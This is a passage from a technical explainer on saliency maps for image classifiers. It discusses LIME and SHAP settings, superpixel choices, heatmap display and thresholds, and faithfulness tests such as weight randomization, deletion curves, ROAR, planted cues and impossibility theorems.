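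Their alternative uses a second network to fill the gap with a plausible background. At first this network sometimes redrew the object, because superpixels often leave a thin rim of it uncovered. In one picture, the rim was enough for the network to redraw three rose hips. Lindl and colleagues solved this by extending the hidden area by a few pixels. The resulting pictures were then much closer to real photographs (a distance of 6.7) than pictures filled with flat colour (30.5), although those from an older painting network were further away than either (56.5).

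With the new fill, LIME did pick out the band-aid. This mostly shows that the result makes sense to a person, although a gradient map also suggested that the band-aid mattered. Painted fills change the question slightly, from "What if this region were blank?" to "What if the background continued here?", and the answer now depends on the network that paints the fill as well as the classifier.

With a vision transformer, a program can drop the hidden patches' tokens instead of filling the gap. In tests by Jain and colleagues, a transformer usually kept its label or chose a related one even after losing large parts of the picture, and its LIME maps beat random ones in a test that removed the marked regions. Training convolutional networks with patches missing also reduced the problem, but it produces a different network from the one that needed explaining. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature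 Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output probabilities for the shift that the fill causes, which works even when only the probabilities are available.

### Number of runs

Working without gradients takes more computing time, because the model must be run on each altered picture. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) used a fairly typical LIME set-up, with 1,000 altered pictures per photograph, and displayed the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. Other published set-ups use hundreds to thousands of altered pictures.

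| Method and setting | Runs per photograph |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time across 224 pixels | 441 |
| Learned mask, Fong and Vedaldi | 300, each with a gradient |
| LIME, Boggust and colleagues | 1,000 |
| LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues | 5,000 |
| RISE, VGG-16 | 4,000 |
| RISE, ResNet-50 | 8,000 |

In 2016, explaining one label from a large network with LIME took about ten minutes. Modern hardware has reduced this to seconds or less. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) reports 0.82 seconds per photograph for KernelSHAP with superpixels and 0.02 for Grad-CAM. The difference hardly matters for one photograph, but it does for a million, or when a company charges for each call to its model.

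With too few samples, the result changes from run to run because each run draws different random combinations. Telnoff and colleagues repeated LIME on the same documents with the same settings and compared the rankings of the regions. With superpixels from Quickshift, a common segmentation program, the average rank correlation was only 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. A viewer can't learn much about the classifier from a highlight that moves between runs, and running LIME twice is an easy way to check for this.

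### Superpixels and other units

Superpixels make these methods computationally practical, because a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels but perhaps 50 or a few hundred superpixels. They also look more like parts of an object than single pixels do. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes SLIC, another common program, which starts by placing points evenly across the picture. It then assigns each pixel to the point nearest in colour and position, moves each point to the average of its pixels, and repeats these two steps.

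The program that divides the image into superpixels doesn't recognize objects, so it may split a white ear with a dark edge in two, or merge a black cat's ear with the dark sofa behind it. If a merged patch is important, the highlight doesn't show whether the classifier used the ear or the sofa. If an ear is split, hiding either half may barely change the score, so both halves look unimportant even if the classifier relies on the ear.

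Telnoff and colleagues measured how much the division of the image matters. They explained a classifier's labels for invoices, budgets and forms, and compared three ways of dividing the images: superpixels, rectangles around blocks of text, and plain grids.

| Division of the page | Agreement between runs | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
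| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes and 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

The researchers attribute the better results to units that follow the structure of a document. That can't be the whole reason, because the most stable division was a 4 by 4 grid, which ignores the text. With 16 cells, LIME has only 16 coefficients to estimate, and agreement fell steadily as the researchers added finer grids to the text boxes. Coarse units are stable partly because there are few of them, but a 4 by 4 grid on a cat photograph would cut through the face.

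The text boxes also revealed that the classifier had learned to recognize some document types by the identification codes printed on them, a known shortcut in this collection. Superpixels often obscured this. The choice of unit can thus determine whether a person notices that a classifier is using the wrong evidence.

### Shapes as units

Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that the unit should be something a person can name. Their method, MorphoSHAP, finds connected areas that are brighter or darker than their surroundings at many brightness levels, and fills in any holes. These shapes can lie inside one another, like a pupil in an eye. The method discards most overlapping shapes, sorts the rest into eight levels by size, and labels each one as elongated, circular, triangular, rectangular, polygonal or complex.

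KernelSHAP then estimates each shape's Shapley value by greying out shapes in 1,024 combinations. MorphoSHAP produces a heatmap and a sentence describing the shapes that support the label, such as a large elongated structure and a small circular one. Because shape names mean the same thing in every image, users can count across images to find which shapes typically support a class, which they can't do with superpixels.

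The names describe only geometry, so the viewer still needs the picture. A "small circle" on a cat photograph could be an eye or a button on the sofa. The names are also often wrong. On photographs of traffic signs, whose true shapes are known, the program found and correctly named the sign's shape in 74% of cases. The counts for whole classes may also be unreliable, because rectangles make up 46.2% of the leading shapes for street signs in the paper's text but 10% in its table.

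MorphoSHAP did better than the other methods in most tests that add or delete regions in order of importance, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the tests used MorphoSHAP's own shapes as the regions. Its results barely changed between 256 and 4,096 combinations, so it may need fewer than the 1,024 its designers chose. The fill colour mattered more. Changing it from grey to black lowered MorphoSHAP's score in the adding test from 0.875 to 0.786, mainly because of satellite pictures. The designers also expect the method to work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture, as it easily could with a cat's fur.

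In a user study with 976 trials, 43 participants saw only the region that a method ranked highest and either chose the object from four options or answered that they weren't sure. The visible area was the same size for all methods.

| Method | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP also compute Shapley values, but for regions that they repeatedly split into smaller ones. People answered fastest with MorphoSHAP, at a median of 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time were not statistically significant.

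The paper calls this task forward simulation, which normally means predicting the model's answer, but here people guessed what was in the photograph. The results therefore show that the regions contain recognizable parts of the object, and so are meaningful to people, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone understood the classifier.

Participants then saw the whole photograph with all four heatmaps and picked the explanation they found clearest and most accurate. They chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%, although Grad-CAM's regions had led to slightly more correct guesses. They could not check the heatmaps' accuracy against the classifier, so they were probably judging how neatly the highlighted region fitted the object.

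## Turning importance scores into a picture

The people who chose between MorphoSHAP and Grad-CAM saw coloured pictures, not importance numbers. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito et al., 2025), a review of research on presenting explanations, notes that developers often treat presentation as secondary to generating the explanation. Presentation deserves more care because the same numbers can be drawn as very different pictures, some of which would mislead a viewer even if every number were correct.

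### Which question the picture answers

Someone has to choose which question the picture should answer before drawing it. The husky and shih-tzu questions in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* differ in their reference frame, which is the alternative, if any, that the person asking has in mind. Questions can also differ in granularity, which is how broad the class is, such as a single breed or all dogs. Fur texture might be a good answer to "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" but irrelevant to "Why dog and not cat?"

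Most attribution methods can answer all of these questions, because they will explain any number that the user computes from the class scores.

| Question | Number to explain |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | Husky score |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Husky score − shih-tzu score |
| Why dog? | Sum of the scores for all dog breeds |
| Why dog and not cat? | Sum for all dog breeds − sum for all cat breeds |

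Suppose the legs add 2 points to both the husky score and the shih-tzu score, and the pale eyes add 1.5 points to the husky score only. The map for "Why husky?" highlights the legs most strongly. The map for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" gives the legs zero and highlights only the eyes. Someone who mistook the second map for the first would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores legs.

Smilkov and colleagues compared two classes another way. They made a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other, with red for the first class and blue for the second. This is riskier because the scaling can hide a real difference between the classes. If the legs add 2 points to the husky score but only 0.2 to the shih-tzu score, and are the strongest region in both maps, both values become 1 and their difference is 0.

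The usual tests of faithfulness remove the highlighted pixels and track the score of one class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* argues that these tests only evaluate answers to "Why husky?". A map that highlights the legs could pass such a test without distinguishing the two breeds, because removing the legs lowers both scores. The paper also criticizes existing contrastive measures, one of which does not take the alternative class into account. It proposes four new measures, for different combinations of reference frame and granularity.

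A method called iterated integrated attributions, which combines gradients from several layers, did best on all four new measures but came third of five on an older contrastive measure. The researchers treat this as a sign that the older measure is flawed, but three of them had also developed the method, and the disagreement could equally mean that the new measures favour it.

### Evidence against the label

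Grad-CAM discards negative values, but many other methods produce both positive and negative values. The software can show the two in different colours, drop the negative values, or ignore the sign and show only the size of each value.

Smilkov and colleagues got clearer importance maps for ordinary photographs by ignoring the sign of the gradient. Brightening a white ball on a dark background may raise the "ball" score, while brightening a dark ball on a white background may lower it, so the sign is a poor guide to whether the ball mattered. The sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white.

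Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, coloured positive pixels green and negative pixels red. Many red pixels lay on the other side of an edge from green ones and only added clutter, but occasionally a whole feature lowered the label's score. They recommend showing experts both colours first and dropping the red if it proves redundant. Ignoring the sign would make a floppy ear that lowered the cat score look the same as a whisker that raised it.

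### Setting the scale

The largest importance number differs greatly from one image to the next, so researchers usually rescale each map separately. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, describe two common formulas:

max normalization: s / max(s)

min-max normalization: (s − min(s)) / (max(s) − min(s))

Here s is the importance of a pixel, and the program takes the maximum and minimum over the whole map. Both formulas give every map a pixel with the value 1, which makes faint patterns visible but also makes weak evidence look strong. If the top region adds 0.60 to the cat probability in one photograph and 0.006 in another, both regions are bright red. Min-max normalization can also colour regions that had no effect. It turns importances of −2, 0 and 2 into 0, 0.5 and 1, so the neutral region gets a medium colour.

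*A Note about* (2018) describes how the sum of the integrated gradients fell toward zero as researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones. The normalized pictures did not show this decline.

Using one scale for all images preserves such differences, but a map with only small scores may then look blank. Either way, the picture needs a colour bar with the original numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend labelling the picture with the class, the prediction score and the meaning of the colours.

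Within a single picture, a few extreme pixels can make the others too dark to see. On a photograph of a fireboat, Sundararajan and colleagues found that a linear scale showed only about the 500 strongest pixels, which held 7.7% of the total importance. Across 63 images, showing 80% would take about 150,000 pixels out of a million. To fix this, they capped all values at the 99th percentile. Before capping, some of the pixels needed to show 75% of the importance in the fireboat picture had a brightness of about 10 out of 255, which looks black. Capping raised their brightness to about 50. The drawback is that the top 1% of pixels all look equally important.

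The software can then tidy the picture by filling small holes and deleting stray specks. Unlike SmoothGrad, this changes only the picture, not the importance scores. Tidying helps people see shapes, but if the classifier relies on a fine, speckled texture, it may remove that texture from the picture.

### Where to cut

An outline, a box or a mask needs a threshold, the lowest importance that still counts as highlighted. Suppose a photograph shows a cat's face peeping out of a blanket. The face fills the four middle cells of this grid (rows 2 and 3, columns B and C), and the other cells show the blanket. Each number is a cell's importance after max normalization.

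| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The program keeps the cells at or above the threshold and draws the smallest box around them.

| Threshold | Cells in the box | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | The top half of the face |
| 0.5 | 4 | The whole face and nothing else |
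| 0.2 | 12 | The face and eight cells of blanket |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier seems to have recognized the face, but at 0.2 it seems to have needed the blanket, even though the classifier and the scores are the same. The box at 0.2 also includes a cell with an importance of only 0.10, because boxes have to be rectangular.

*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports the same effect on radar images. A threshold of 45% of the maximum gave a box that fitted the target. At a lower threshold of 30%, the box included too much background, and at higher thresholds it covered only part of the target. The best threshold differed between images.

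Researchers who use saliency maps to locate objects have often fixed the threshold at 0.2. Choe and colleagues argue that this is unfair because the best value depends on the data and the network. Researchers had reported that newer methods beat CAM by up to 13 percentage points on bird photographs. But when Choe and colleagues gave each method its own best threshold and the same labelled images for tuning, all five newer methods they tested on every dataset scored slightly worse than CAM on average.

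Sometimes no threshold gives a good outline of the object. Photographs of ducks contain a lot of water and not much of the ducks' feet, so water may be stronger evidence for "duck" than feet are. Any threshold low enough to include the feet then also includes the water. The result is a bad outline of a duck, though it could still be faithful to the classifier.

### Heatmaps, outlines, boxes and masks

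Heatmaps are the most common way to display importance scores, according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025). Each display method has its own advantage and can mislead viewers in a different way.

| Display | Advantage | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Shows degrees of importance | Colours hide the photograph, and a jump in colour can look like a jump in importance |
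| Outline | Leaves the photograph visible | Everything inside looks equally important |
| Superpixels | Look like parts of objects | The crisp edges come from the segmentation program, not the classifier |
| Box | Quick to read | The corners take in unimportant areas |
| Mask that hides the rest | Directs attention to the evidence | The viewer can't see what the classifier disregarded |

People see changes in brightness more clearly than changes in hue, as *Interactive Extraction of High-Frequency Aesthetically-Coherent Colormaps* (2026) notes. A heatmap is therefore easier to read if its colours get steadily brighter as importance rises. Even then, a region with twice the importance won't look exactly twice as bright. Laying the heatmap over a grey copy of the photograph keeps the heatmap's colours from mixing with the photograph's, but it also hides the original colours, which the classifier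 may have used.

Masks avoid this problem. *SketchXplain* (2026) includes a display that shows only the important parts of a face, such as an open mouth for the label "happy". The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) uses the importance scores as a soft mask over the photograph. If the mask works by dimming less important pixels, a black cat looks black whether or not it is important.

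Sundararajan and colleagues tested some of these choices with five eye doctors, using a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The doctors compared two drawings of the same integrated gradients and chose the one that better supported their assessment. On 87 images, they preferred the plain linear version to a capped one by about two to one. The plain version missed more of the important features, but the capped one highlighted more of what the doctors considered irrelevant. On 51 images, they preferred outlines to the capped version, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed more features.

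The study recorded the doctors' preferences, not whether any drawing improved their diagnoses. The less popular drawing can also reveal more. In one eye image, the capped version highlighted a notch at the edge of the picture. The notch isn't a sign of disease, but the researchers suspect that it identified the make of camera, and that some makes were used to photograph more patients with certain grades of disease. A developer would want to see that shortcut, even if a doctor found the highlight irrelevant.

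In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | No explanation | Heatmap | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.24 | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Complete | 1.85 | 2.03 | 2.91 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.64 | 2.06 | 3.36 |
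| Usable in practice | 2.64 | 2.42 | 3.55 |

The box was rated best on all four questions, and the heatmap was rated worse than no explanation on three of them. But the two displays did not come from the same scores, and the box resembled the marks people draw around a diseased area. The ratings may therefore reflect what the displays highlighted as much as how they looked. Across all explanation types in the study, half of the participants trusted incorrect diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses.

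### How the display changes people's judgement

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) makes a cleaner comparison by drawing the same scores in different ways. Each of three groups of 30 people saw Grad-CAM maps of ordinary photographs as either masks, heatmaps, or contour lines like those on a hiking map.

In each of 60 trials, a participant saw a photograph with the object outlined and nine drawings of one saliency map. The drawings differed only in their settings. For a mask, the setting was the threshold. For contours, it was the importance at which the lines began. Heatmaps had two settings, p₀ and p₁:

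colour value = 0 if s ≤ p₀; (s − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀) if s is between them; 1 if s ≥ p₁

Participants selected every drawing that captured the object well, and were allowed to select none. The researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous maps. One third of the maps extended past the object's edges, one third covered only part of the object, and one third did some of both.

The type of display made little difference when a map fitted the object badly. As the fit improved, people accepted heatmaps and contours more readily than masks. For every extra 0.1 of overlap with the object, on a scale from 0 to 1, they accepted about 0.85 more of the nine contour drawings and 0.80 more of the heatmaps, but only 0.44 more of the masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six heatmaps, while another accepted three masks. Zhao and colleagues think people ignore the faint parts of a heatmap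 but can't do this with a mask, because every visible part looks equally important.

People also tolerated oversized highlights better than undersized ones. They accepted an average of 3.59 drawings when the map spilled over the object and 2.41 when it covered only part of it. A blob that covers a cat and some of the sofa may therefore seem better than a highlight on one ear, even if the classifier used only the ear. Instructions could change this preference. Prabhakaran and colleagues told participants to avoid highlights too broad to be informative, which may have helped MorphoSHAP's compact shapes win the vote.

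People preferred higher thresholds for maps that highlighted too much, because these shrank the highlighted area, and lower thresholds for maps that highlighted too little. A designer who adjusts the threshold for each image can therefore make both kinds of map look better aligned than they are. Zhao and colleagues built a tool that predicts which settings people will accept. It could help designers avoid confusing displays, but equally help them make a poor map look convincing.

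The study used a single attribution method and measured only whether people thought a highlight matched an object. It did not ask them to predict what the classifier would do. It is good evidence that the way scores are drawn affects how meaningful an explanation is to people, but it doesn't show which display gives them the most accurate idea of the model.

Viewers could also set the threshold themselves. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) showed 24 people mock explanations of a bird classifier, including a mask that grew or shrank as they moved a slider. Half said sliders made the explanations less overwhelming. Labels that named a bird part when participants pointed at it were more popular than either sliders or a fixed picture. None of the interactive displays significantly improved participants' ratings of how well they understood the model.

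Panigrahi and colleagues recommend a default picture that makes sense without adjustment, since some people will never use the slider. They also warn that interactive explanations could encourage confirmation bias. For example, someone who expects the classifier to look at the bird's beak can move the slider until only the beak is visible.

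## Checking that the picture reflects the model

A saliency map can look sensible for reasons unrelated to the classifier, even if nobody has adjusted it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector didn't use the classifier at all, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. The sharpest edges in a photograph of a bird usually belong to the bird, so a map that only traces edges will appear to explain the label.

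Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the network's weights, the photograph or the training data.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues' main test has four steps:

1. Compute the map for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until all the weights are random.
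4. Compare each new map with the original, for instance by the rank correlation of the pixels' importance.

Replacing a network's weights with random ones erases what it learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In tests on a large photograph classifier and several smaller networks, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same, even when every weight was random.

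The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomized many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But when the ranking included the sign, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input, since even random numbers multiplied by a photograph look somewhat like the photograph. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this multiplication, and integrated gradients then responded clearly to the randomization.

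A second version of the test randomizes the training labels instead. The network memorized the random labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training pictures but only chance accuracy on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label.

### Criticism of the randomization test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the result depends on the pictures. A random network may respond to a handwritten digit simply because nothing else is in the picture. The trained network also uses the digit, so the two maps can be similar and both correct. To separate the two maps, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. This network's guided backpropagation map for an intact digit differed clearly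 from the random network's.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test gives noisy maps good scores. Researchers often compare maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look patch by patch. A method that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would get an almost perfect score, because no two of its maps would be alike. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which may be partly why they score so well.

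Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing the last layers leaves much of the network intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later ones can't use it, whatever their weights. A faithful map then shouldn't highlight the lake before or after the randomization. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry numbers past each group of layers, the class scores stayed correlated with the original ones after the researchers randomized a layer. When the network's output stays similar, a map that also stays similar is correct.

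In a test that covered parts of the picture, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from the randomization test. Binder and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the randomization test alone to rank methods.

I think the test is still useful for ruling methods out, if the researcher randomizes the whole network and checks that the network's scores have changed. The argument about intact early layers doesn't explain why guided backpropagation maps survive complete randomization. But passing the test is weak evidence that a map reflects the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the maps from a new transformer design changed a lot under randomization, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The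 result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a misleading map can depend on them too.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test checks how a map ranks pixels by importance. A program removes the pixels ranked highest first, usually by making them black or grey, and records the class score as it goes. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly. The area under the curve of these scores summarizes the result, and a smaller area is better.

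Suppose a program removes a cat photograph's pixels in four equal steps, once in the map's order and once in random order.

| Pixels removed | Cat score, map's order | Cat score, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Area under the curve | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Each step contributes its width, 0.25, times the average of the scores at its two ends. For the map's order:

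0.25 × (0.675 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.075) = 0.30

The random order provides a baseline, because an area of 0.30 can't be interpreted on its own. If the classifier had given the intact photograph a score of only 0.40, almost any order would have produced a small area.

The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both measures in the paper that introduced RISE. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites one of their examples, in which hiding about 4% of the pixels was enough to change the label.

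*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that the deletion test favours sharp maps, while the insertion test favours more spread-out ones because they add helpful secondary details early. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an image that looks nothing like a photograph.

### Retraining after deletion

As with LIME, deletion produces pictures unlike the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the label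 was still there, though the original network couldn't use it.

An alternative called ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures, and measures its accuracy. If the accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones can't replace.

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

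On photographs, common methods such as plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, but two of its variants did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other uses their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) got a similar result for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on small pictures, where accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed.

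ROAR's weakness is that it evaluates a retrained network instead of the one that needs explaining. Suppose a cat classifier relies entirely on sofas, and a map correctly highlights them. Once the sofas are removed, the retrained network learns to use the cats' faces. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives a faithful map a bad result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and recommend testing several levels of removal, but this wouldn't help here unless one of the levels also removed the faces.

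The shape of the removed area also affects the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph at random, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle. The retrained network's accuracy was 71.0% without the scattered pixels and 28.2% without the rectangle. By ROAR's standard, the random rectangle is therefore a much better explanation, even though neither choice used any information about the network.

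Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant that, according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), avoids retraining and with it 99% of the computation. A broad blob therefore has an advantage over scattered dots in both tests, even if the dots are more faithful.

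### Planting a cue

Another approach is to create a case where the researcher knows what the network uses. Suppose the researcher adds a small yellow square to the corner of every dog photograph in the training set, and to no cat photographs. After training, the researcher pastes the square onto new photographs of cats. If the network now labels them "dog", it relies on the square, and the map for "dog" should highlight the square in these photographs. The test on cats is essential because the network might have ignored the square and learned to recognize dogs, in which case a map that left out the square would be correct.

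Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced two measures that suit this kind of test:

mass accuracy = importance inside the cue / total importance

rank accuracy = share of the K most important pixels that lie inside the cue

Mass accuracy is the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the cue. If the yellow square covers 400 of about 50,000 pixels, a map that spreads its importance evenly has a mass accuracy of 0.8%. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's K most important pixels that fall inside the cue, where K is the number of pixels in the cue. A map with 240 of its top 400 pixels inside the square has a rank accuracy of 60%.

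Arras and colleagues' own test uses computer-drawn scenes of three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey floor. A network answers questions about the scenes, and the answer to 39,761 of them depends on a single object. That object's exact location is known because software draws the scene. Different questions about the same scene should produce different highlights, so a method can't do well just by tracing everything visible. The pictures are also the same kind the network was trained on, which avoids the main objection to deletion tests.

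Yona and Greenfeld placed photographs from two groups side by side, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso and not the baboon, but for a random network they highlighted both objects. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this test, though it had failed the original randomization test. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, so their result shows that the method can find the right object, but not how often it does.

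A method that finds a planted cue may still miss other kinds of evidence. A yellow square is compact and easy to highlight, while a real shortcut might be a faint texture or the colour of the whole picture. Planting the cue also requires training a new network, and the method may work better on that network than on the original. A failure is more informative, because if a method misses a yellow square that decides the label, there is little reason to trust it with anything subtler.

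### An impossibility theorem

These tests examine particular maps and networks, whereas *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a map can guarantee about any network. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if the importance numbers add up to the change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, a pixel's importance depends only on its own function.

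An example with one feature shows the problem. Let x be how clearly a cat's whiskers show, with x = 0 in the baseline and x = 1 in the photograph. Two networks compute the cat score differently:

network A: f(x) = 0.5x

network B: f(x) = 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1.5 − x

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the photograph, so any complete method gives the whiskers an importance of 0.5 in both networks. But making the whiskers slightly clearer raises A's score and lowers B's. This difference appears in the gradient, which is 0.5 for A and −1 for B, but not in the importance.

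Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any behaviour a user might want to tell apart, if the networks are flexible enough. Suppose the user wants to know whether a network responds to small changes in a pixel. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting a response, specificity is the probability of correctly detecting that there is none, and both refer to the worst case among the possible networks. Then for any rule based on the pixel's importance:

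sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than a coin. In particular, positive importance doesn't imply that increasing the feature will raise the score, and zero importance doesn't imply that the network ignores the feature.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof, so the researchers also tested real networks, including ones trained on three collections of small images. They changed single pixels and checked whether the importance numbers predicted the effect on the score. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing, and so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. On tables of numbers, those three sometimes did much better than guessing.

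People rarely care about single pixels, so the image experiments are weaker evidence about whether a highlighted ear matters. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but only for changes that stop short of the baseline, so it doesn't make the numbers meaningless. Integrated gradients still divides up the difference between the photograph's score and the black picture's score, which is a legitimate thing to want to know, but it is a mistake to read the result as a prediction about small changes to the photograph.

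The theorem doesn't apply to methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE, because they aren't complete. Their reliability therefore remains an open question, as they have no comparable guarantee either. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a group of correlated features, and proposes assigning importance to groups of features instead of single ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then running the network many times to answer it. Assuming a limit on how fast the network's score can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a network is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. That is a lot of computing for ten pixels, but checking only whether removing the watermark changes the label takes far fewer runs.

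### Equally accurate networks with different maps

Even a faithful map describes only one network. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested how far maps carry over from one network to another. They adapted six existing networks, ten times each, to predict how authentic people would find 1,367 AI-generated images. Each time, they used different random starting weights and training images, and they compared the resulting maps.

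| Network | Correlation with human ratings | Grad-CAM agreement between runs | LIME agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The maps were stable within each design but agreed much less between designs. Agreement between designs was low to moderate for Grad-CAM, low for LIME, and near zero for a method that covers small squares, except between the two VGG networks (0.35). DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins predicted the ratings about equally well, so a researcher couldn't use accuracy to choose between their maps.

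The stability within designs is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers retrained only the last few layers of each network, so the ten versions had the same feature maps. The disagreement between designs doesn't prove that any of the maps are wrong, because the networks may use different evidence. The two VGG networks, for example, seem to have predicted authenticity almost entirely from image quality. But the disagreement does mean that a map from an accurate network is weak evidence about what people look at, as Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude, and equally weak evidence about what another accurate network uses.

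### Matching the method to the network

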